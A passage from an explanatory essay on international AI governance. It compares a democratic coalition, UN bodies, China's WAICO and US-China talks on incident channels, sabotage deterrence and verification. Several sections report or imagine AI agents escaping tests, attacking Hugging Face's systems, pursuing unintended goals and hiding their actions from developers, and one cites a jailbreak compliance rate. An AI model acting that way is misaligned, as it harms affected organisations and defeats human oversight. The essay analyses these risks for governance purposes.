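In his defence, Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also names AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power, and he asks for laws that would bind his own firm. He still has a conflict of interest, which matters most for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as his forecast of what a swarm of agents could do within a year. Outsiders can judge the three steps on their merits, and Karpf, who does not want Amodei to set the pace, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse.

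### The Atlantic Council's version

The Atlantic Council's AI commission supports a similar coalition, but out of concern that allies are losing trust in the United States. Its *Allies and partners* argues that selling them a wholly American set of chips, models and applications will not work. European governments fear that Washington could use a "kill switch", shutting down their AI systems to win a diplomatic dispute. The commission prefers "allied AI stacks", in which partners supply some parts, especially where the United States is weak, as in chip manufacturing and open-source models. An ally that makes an essential part could retaliate if Washington cut it off.

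The brief also calls for compatible standards and shared public institutions. For testing, this could mean that a Japanese institute examines how a model behaves in Japanese and an American regulator accepts the result. Partners would have the staff and equipment to check American claims themselves, which a bank in Lagos or a ministry in Jakarta cannot do when it buys a tested model. The commission also has American business in mind, and treats foreign rules on where data must be stored as an obstacle that could cost American companies contracts. Many of its proposed partners regard such rules as protection.

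### Coalitions that exist

Governments have already set up a network for testing AI. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In joint exercises, several institutes test the same models and compare methods. The first exercise used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Later ones covered more languages and then AI agents. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the American and British institutes had done. The network can improve technical standards, but it cannot require a developer to submit a model for testing.

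A second group, Pax Silica, aims to make the supply chains for AI more secure. The United States founded it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. On 15 November 2026 those six countries and the United Kingdom, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the declaration covers sensitive technology, such as chips and the knowledge needed to make them, and critical infrastructure, such as ports and power grids. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that the signatories committed to stronger safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of AI technology. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists working groups on innovation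 policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security.

None of the three news reports mentions a duty to test models, disclose accidents or delay a dangerous release. The reports may have missed a clause, but the passages VOA quotes concern economic coercion, market distortion and private investment. On this evidence, the pact protects the technological lead without committing anyone to use it for safety. The working group on security might take up testing later. Six of the ten signatories (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) belong directly to the institute network and could draw on it.

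### Partners' share in decisions

The day after Singapore signed the declaration, the US Commerce Department filed the rule that made Singapore one of five countries needing a licence for advanced American chips. In Amodei's coalition, by contrast, members would "freely share chips". Washington had also acted alone in the week it founded Pax Silica, when Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, The Straits Times reported in *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China*. Washington was asking its partners to help guard the supply chain while making the most important export decisions itself.

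Amodei could reply that he opposes chip sales to China and that his coalition would work differently. But he also promises that every state keeps full authority over its own affairs, which would leave the United States in control of its export licences. To give partners a real say, Washington would have to accept limits on that control, such as a rule that it cannot restrict chip exports to a member without a joint decision. Some allies could bargain for this. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines to offer, but Kenya, a founding member of the institute network, has no comparable leverage.

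### Who counts as a democracy

Washington appears to choose partners for their place in the supply chain and its trust in their export controls. The November declaration's signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, monarchies whose voters cannot replace their rulers, while the new licence list includes Brazil and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections. Pax Silica never claimed to be a league of democracies, so its membership is not hypocritical, but it is a poor match for the coalition Amodei describes. He lists undemocratic countries with large data centres as a risk because their governments could seize the machines.

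His answer is to admit less democratic states once they meet the coalition's standards, including safeguards against AI-powered repression. *Policy on the AI Exponential* does not specify which body would decide whether a state has met them, or what happens when an existing member stops doing so. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second only to China's rulers among the possible abusers and says that safeguards in some of them are already eroding, so Current Affairs is not quite fair to accuse him of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. But his warning makes these omissions more serious, because if the eroding democracy were the United States, its partners would depend on its chips and models while trying to discipline it.

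### Why excluded states should accept the result

The coalition offers outsiders a share in AI's benefits and the chance to join. This may be a good bargain for a poor democracy that wants better medicines and has no AI industry to protect. China's leaders would see it differently. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes the 2024 plan as first persuading autocracies to stop competing and then using AI to defeat their censorship. A government is unlikely to give up its best means of resisting a coalition that hopes to weaken its rule. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

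The way supporters talk about China may also make agreement harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. He suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose.

As a fallback, Amodei argues that the coalition will be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" any states that never join. This may reassure members, but it gives excluded states no reason to regard the coalition's rules as fair. A country outside the coalition would still benefit if the extra time prevented an engineered pandemic, but it would have had no say in how much risk the members took in the meantime.

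### Whether seeking a lead provokes a race

The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Chinese leaders who watch Washington tighten chip controls might conclude that the slowdown is a trick and speed up. Zvi argues similarly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by racing to stay in front, induces other companies to race. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

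He has long argued that one can fear a race and still support export controls, telling ChinaTalk that the two "aren't really opposed". Anthropic argues that when a rival is close behind, companies cut safety tests and governments hesitate to regulate them, so a comfortable lead leaves more room for caution. The company also notes that Beijing began its large chip programmes years before the American controls. The controls therefore did not start China's effort, but they may have intensified it.

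Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. It cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common jailbreaking technique, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That is a good reason to worry about misuse of Chinese models. But keeping chips from China would not have prevented the incident that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown, which happened at an American company, or the similar, less severe ones he acknowledges at Anthropic.

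Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects the strategy as "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. A lead may give the coalition time to be careful if its members can control the AI they build, but if they can't, their own models endanger them however far behind China is. Amodei's embedded evaluators and speed limits address that danger, and democracies could adopt both without first securing a longer lead.

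## The case for rules made by all states

Universalists want every state to share in making the rules because AI developed in one country can cause harm in another. An AI system that escapes its developers' control in California can damage a hospital's computers in Uruguay, which belongs to neither Pax Silica nor the network of testing institutes. Spain's representative told the UN General Assembly in February 2026 that AI creates an interdependence that calls for "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

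Their argument is partly about fairness, since whoever writes a rule decides which harms it covers, and a distant government may overlook those that matter most to a poorer country. A July 2026 report by the UN's scientific panel found that many developing countries depend on AI they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt (summarised in WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up*, 2026). By the same report's figures, third states together have only a tenth of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers (cited in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

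Universalists also argue that rivals will follow only rules they helped to write. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so the democracies could agree on strict tests among themselves without binding any developer in China. Suppose an American company's AI agents break out of a test and take over servers in eleven countries. A rule written in Washington might require the company to inform an American agency, which could keep the news from the servers' owners. If the eleven governments had helped to write the rule, they would have insisted on being told immediately. A company in Shanghai would have the same duty only if China had agreed to it.

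However, a state that takes part may not keep its word. In 2025 the United States let the UN set up its AI bodies without a vote, but less than six months later it voted against the first appointments.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members decided to create a scientific panel on AI and start a worldwide dialogue about governing it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted by consensus on 26 August, sets out the details. Consensus at the UN means that no state asked for a vote, though some may have disliked the text.

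The forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first two are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel publishes a yearly report and shorter briefs on particular topics. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can say that a safeguard fails in most tests but cannot tell governments to ban the models that rely on it.

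The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. The two co-chairs write a summary, but governments do not negotiate a joint text. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* announces the second meeting for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. This meeting will go slightly further because its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for international governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, when the Assembly can also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue. Neither body deals with military AI.

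In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the forty experts by 117 votes to 2, after the United States had asked for a recorded vote. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained; Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The vote is better evidence of American isolation than of worldwide enthusiasm, because only about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members voted in favour and 72 did not vote.

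Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN's digital office lists the co-chairs' four areas of emerging agreement in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI can help development if countries build the capacity to use it well, since access alone is not enough.
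- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights need protection throughout an AI system's life, and children need it most.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four mentions loss of control or the testing of frontier models. Opening the process to everyone changed what it covered, which matters to anyone who wants universal rules mainly to prevent catastrophes.

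### The panel's findings

In its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chiefly warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. Ressa said that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific support. Some concern harms that an American security test would probably miss, such as errors in machine translation of some languages that can affect diagnoses and treatment, as The Standard reported in *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel counted more than forty frameworks and guidelines for governing AI and found that hardly anyone tests whether they work. A new UN framework would have the same weakness unless someone checked its results.

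On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

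The panel's first explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that a local failure could spread across borders and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. That supports the universalists' premise about exposure, though it does not show that a body of 193 states would manage the danger well.

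The resolution gives the panel no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records, so the panel has to rely on what companies, evaluators and researchers disclose. Its advantage is that it can publish without anyone's approval, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The Dialogue also has no power to regulate. So far, the UN process has produced shared evidence but no technical standard or binding rule.

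### What developing countries and middle powers ask for

Developing countries want to take part in decisions about AI and to have the means to do so. Uruguay, speaking in February for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, called for international frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries". Iran's representative wanted poorer states to benefit from impartial scientific advice. El Salvador's co-chair said in Geneva that many governments had been "eager to finally have a say", according to the UN transcript *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

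Before the Geneva meeting, organisations and individuals sent the UN more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means trained staff, computing power and public institutions that can handle AI. It overlaps with safety, because a health ministry without engineers cannot check the chatbots its clinics use. But a government can spend capacity-building money on a data centre that does not improve safety.

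Middle powers, which have influence but cannot dominate, tend to ask for sound procedures. Britain wanted the UN's scientific panel to publish its rules for handling evidence and disagreement. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and a group of other states, called the panel's independence essential to its legitimacy. Australia, Israel and South Korea joined that statement two months after helping to launch Pax Silica, an American supply-chain pact, so they evidently saw no contradiction between the pact and the panel.

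Estonia's co-chair had larger ambitions. He hoped Geneva would lead to AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN, and wanted AI to become a global public good. The panel's reports are already close to being a global public good because anyone can read them.

### China's proposals

China has competed for the same countries' support with the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All of 2024 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025. The 2023 initiative says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which China hosted in Shanghai in July 2026, describes this approach as people-centred, fair and inclusive. It calls on states to balance development with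 security and to correct an "unfair distribution of power".

On 16 July, the day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They included Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. A photo caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also lists Brazil as a founder. The agreement describes an independent organisation based in Shanghai that will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

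Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported that he offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. Xi said that AI should stay under human control. He opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above others', an obvious reference to American export controls.

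By November WAICO had grown to 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* lists the organisation's tasks as exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and teaching, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. The list doesn't include inspections or penalties. WAICO isn't universal either. The Business Times' *Waico* pointed out that no member of the G7 or the EU was among the first 29 signatories.

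UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that every nation needs a say in governing AI and that this cannot be left to a handful of countries or companies, a principle that applies to China as much as to the United States.

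In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that China's approach embeds the Communist Party's political preferences. They say Chinese regulators have so far understood a model's safety mainly as the safety of the regime. They cite a safety benchmark, from a think tank under China's industry ministry, that grades models partly on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty, historical questions and major national policies. If other countries adopted such tests, a model could fail for giving an accurate answer about Taiwan. Wong and Fedasiuk also expect Chinese standards to make exporting easier for Chinese companies and costlier for American ones.

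The benchmark is good evidence of how China governs AI at home, but weaker evidence about WAICO, which did not yet exist when Wong and Fedasiuk wrote and whose published aims concern cooperation and training. A member could accept the training and ignore the political tests, though this might be harder if its officials had learned their methods in Shanghai. The United States also grades models on politics, since the AI Action Plan requires CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to take part in multilateral frameworks and shape them, because Beijing will gain influence from American absence even if its own engagement is mostly for show.

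### The American objection

The administration has chosen to stay out of global AI governance. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit. On 24 September 2025, a month after the Assembly had set up the panel, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In a written statement, the United States called such efforts "counterproductive". In New Delhi in February 2026, shortly before an expected leaders' statement, Kratsios warned against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralized control" (Daily Tribune, *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

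Washington objects on grounds of sovereignty. It argued at the UN that each country should keep control of its own AI policy, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. When the Assembly voted on the panel, the American representative called it a "significant overreach" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

The officials could have made a stronger case. If Brazil adopts a bad rule for medical AI, doctors elsewhere can keep working under a better one, and Brazil can learn from them. A bad global rule would leave nobody to learn from, and changing it would require the same slow agreement that produced it. Authoritarian governments would also vote on the rules, and they could support strict ones knowing that journalists and courts would expose American violations sooner than their own.

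This is a serious argument against a world regulator, but the UN has not created one. The United States voted against a panel of forty scientists that may not even make recommendations. It has some reason to be suspicious of what comes next, because Guterres called in Geneva for far-reaching, worldwide controls on AI, according to UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Still, a treaty could not bind the United States without an American signature, so Washington could join the discussion and still refuse to be bound by the result.

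Sovereignty also protects a country only from dangers that it can stop at home. Uruguay can decide which AI its hospitals buy, but it has no power over a training run in California. Kratsios avoided this difficulty in September 2025 by dismissing existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, as an "ideological fixation" (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). The attack on Hugging Face, less than a year later, did not threaten humanity's survival, but it makes a blanket dismissal of loss of control harder to defend. In September 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the administration and its allies as lonely, although the administration agreed that month to a dialogue with China.

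### Speed, expertise and enforcement

The UN is slow. Its scientific panel published its first report 21 months after the decision to create the panel, and the full version will not appear until 2027. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". The panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

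The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack only about two months later. It could publish that quickly because the brief needed agreement from forty scientists and no governments. This suggests a division of labour in which scientists give quick warnings, national authorities respond at once, and states negotiate lasting rules more slowly.

Unequal expertise may be harder to overcome. The panel found that most countries, even some rich ones, lack the technical knowledge to assess the newest models or help govern them meaningfully. Even with equal votes, their delegates may therefore end up choosing between drafts written by American companies and Chinese ministries. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN launched in July to widen access to AI, illustrates the danger. Its forty-odd members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE,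 but nobody from universities or campaign groups, according to Stokel-Walker.

Universalists reply that countries can pool their experts, as they have done in the panel, and that capacity-building will gradually produce more. Both points are reasonable, but training an evaluator takes years, and models change several times in that time. American participation would help in the meantime, because American laboratories and agencies employ many of the people who know how to run the tests.

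Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for rules made by all states, but aviation offers a partial answer. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, cannot enforce its standards itself, but a country may refuse aircraft whose certificates fall below the agreed minimum, so airlines want their governments to comply. States could likewise agree to keep untested models out of their markets, and even OpenAI could not easily ignore a hundred or more countries acting together. This method would fail for open-weight models because anyone can download them without permission.

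The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, and it can impose sanctions. The Stimson Center found that states disagreed in the 2025 debate about whether the Council should have a role in governing AI. Even if they settled that question, the Council could not restrain frontier developers unless the United States and China both agreed, because each has a veto.

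## The case for an agreement between the United States and China

Either the United States or China can defeat a rule on AI without using its veto. Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, said the two countries have 90 per cent of the world's AI capability and should consider a set of rules, according to World Journal's *中美博弈新戰場*. A ban on a dangerous kind of training run would achieve little if these two carried on, even if every other state adopted it, but if they alone stopped, most of the danger would go away, at least until others caught up.

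Supporters of an agreement between the United States and China want the rules to start with those two governments. Each would limit itself in exchange for the same limit on its rival, so neither would have to accept the other's leadership. Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries should pursue practical cooperation while they compete. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress in Washington, proposes that the two governments define urgent safety concerns together and share research.

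Both countries have reason to worry about models from either side. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company investigated with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. Chinese regulators have listed loss of control as a possible future danger since September 2024, and in July Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Xi's statement and others like it. MIRI, an American research institute, was looking for signs of willingness to cooperate, so its selection is probably favourable.

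Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security, describes the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma. She writes in *習近平訪美* (2026) that as calls to slow down grow louder, everyone moves faster, because nobody wants to pause alone.

### The September texts

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Bessent's account of its purpose fits American primacy better than an agreement between equals. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that he doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and that he wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world".

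During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House published its account on the night of 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

| | American text | Chinese text (English version) |
|---|---|---|
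| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Both governments confirm in writing that they will talk about risks and set up a channel. An exchange in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. That disagreement is harmless as long as both names cover the same systems. Neither text defines an incident, which matters more.

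In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compared the American and Chinese accounts of the May summit and concluded that the two governments meant different things by "strategic stability".

### From Bessent's speech to the Miami summit

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the dialogue to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried Reuters' report of the speech. This was an American expectation, and the September texts do not mention test methods. Two days later, China's state-owned China Daily replied that dialogue would help to control risks, and that Washington was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting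 high-tech exports.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, which CNA reported, they agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, and Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The White House had not yet published its own account.

On 20 November Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions" made by SI and not to let it act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents Bessent's account alongside Xinhua's, in which Xi spoke of human control in general. Xi's words are compatible with a military understanding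 but do not confirm one.

Bessent's two phrases also differ in scope. A ship's defences may have to shoot down a missile within seconds. A rule about "any military decisions" would cover that, while a rule about "major military actions" might not.

The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, adds that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would start or how the two countries would apply them. The announcement was still a change of direction, because Trump had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September.

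CNA and Reuters described talks between the presidents in Shenzhen but no separate session of the Dialogue, although both September texts included a commitment to hold one by the end of November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected that meeting to deal with import duties and the tariff truce, and did not mention a text on guardrails. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's exchange of test methods would be a natural start, though the governments would find it easier to agree on a test than to agree that every developer must run it.

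### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel is a fixed way for one government to tell the other quickly that an AI system has done something dangerous. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system that obliges major AI companies to report serious incidents, so that its government knows about them. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Finally, each would need technical staff, either in an existing safety institute or in a new regulatory body.

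Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a company in Hangzhou and gets into the computers of a hospital in Ohio. The company notices and informs a Chinese agency, as the law requires. The agency's engineers judge that the incident passes the threshold and report to their American counterparts which addresses the agent is using, how it behaves and whether the company has stopped it. The Americans can warn the hospital and check the report against its logs. Without the report, they would see an attack coming from China and might think it was deliberate.

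Choosing the threshold is difficult. Triolo expects that an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In that case, the Chinese agency would send its message when the agent broke in under Triolo's threshold, but might wait until machines stopped working under Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning but produces more messages, and a rival learns something about a company's weaknesses from each one.

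Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel is better suited to accidents, because a government that ordered an attack has little reason to report it. If an incident affected nuclear command systems, she wants the news to reach both leaders quickly.

### Liu Chong's proposal

Engineers need a shared definition of "incident" before they can apply a threshold. Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR, proposed a common vocabulary shortly after the September summit. The South China Morning Post reported his proposal on 30 September, and the Korean news agency Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국* (2026) summarises it.

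Liu wants governments, companies and researchers in both countries to share terms and criteria for three judgements:

- how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy;
- which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident;
- when rising risk means that a developer should slow or stop training.

Liu prefers response levels that change with the risk, rather than fixed "red lines", because the technology moves too fast for anyone to draw a lasting boundary between safe and dangerous. For example, a model that tried to copy itself out of a test might call for extra monitoring, and one that succeeded might call for a halt in training. (These examples are not Liu's.) A fixed line is easier to enforce, however, because a government that has to judge the level of risk can avoid a halt by judging it to be low.

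The plan does not require the two countries to adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology or model parameters, so they could carry it out without competing any less. Liu also argues that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because many leading American models are closed, a demand that suits China. His institute's link to the security ministry gives the proposal some weight, but it is a scholar's suggestion rather than a Chinese negotiating position.

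Some of the groundwork for an agreement exists. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms, according to a June 2026 collection from the Tsinghua centre. Experts can therefore agree on a shared vocabulary, but officials would have to agree on the obligations that use it.

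### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

A shared vocabulary does not stop a government from breaking its promises. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of sabotage could restrain both countries. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They use "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense, not the administration's.

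Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that neither side has much to gain from a bid for AI dominance, because each expects the other to sabotage it. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If one state came close to building a system that could give it dominance, its rival could not safely wait, because the first state might succeed, or might lose control of the system and put everyone in danger. The rival would also have the means to act, since a frontier project depends on large data centres, power supplies and staff, all of which are vulnerable. It could start with spying, go on to covert interference with training and open cyberattacks, and in the end bomb a data centre.

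Deterrence would give the United States and China a way to enforce an agreement without a world court or American leadership. The agreement would also make deterrence safer, because the two countries could specify which projects they regard as a bid for dominance and let each other confirm that ordinary ones are harmless.

A central weakness of superintelligence deterrence is that rivals may not be able to observe each other's progress (Jason Ross Arnold, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025). A decisive advance might come from a better training method in an ordinary-looking data centre, and the rival would see nothing to sabotage. The rival might also mistake a routine project for a bid for superintelligence and attack without cause. A bid also has no single starting point, since AI systems can take over research work gradually.

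In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025) doubt that governments can deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, a strategy known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes its project. If the rival keeps copies of its model elsewhere, destroying one data centre may gain only a few months, and bombing a nuclear power's territory could start a war. Defenders of MAIM can reply that a threat need not be certain to make a government cautious. But uncertainty can also tempt a government to strike early, and a government that expects sabotage may hide its projects, making them even harder to observe.

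AI accidents add another danger, because an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory and breaks into a rival's data centre looks much like sabotage. If both governments were expecting sabotage, they would have even more need for a working channel for communicating about incidents.

### Verification

Verification matters because a government can gain by cheating. Suppose each government assigns a value of 3 to an agreement that both sides keep and 2 to an open race. A government that secretly races while the other complies gets 4 if it isn't detected, and 2 if it is, because the race resumes. If the probability of detection is *p*, the expected value of cheating is 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*. This is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement only if *p* is above one half.

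If undetected cheating could instead bring lasting dominance worth 10, cheating is worth 10 − 8*p*, and the chance of detection, *p*, has to exceed seven eighths to deter it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the two governments could agree on incident reports long before they could trust each other to keep to a slowdown.

Neither country's current rules would give its rival that much confidence. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express), China analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public. China's newest safety framework also covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of tests, but it is only guidance. No independent evaluator has a legal right to follow a training run inside the laboratory. In the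 United States, embedded evaluators depend largely on company promises.

Open-weight models make some of the testing easier, because American testers can download a Chinese one and examine it. But they can do so only after its release, and they cannot learn from its parameters what happened during training. Chinese testers cannot download closed American models.

The military understanding would be harder to check than either. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. A warship looks the same whether an officer or a program decides to fire. Even an officer who gives the order may only be approving the machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council fears that commanders will develop this habit under wartime pressure.

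### Durability under rivalry

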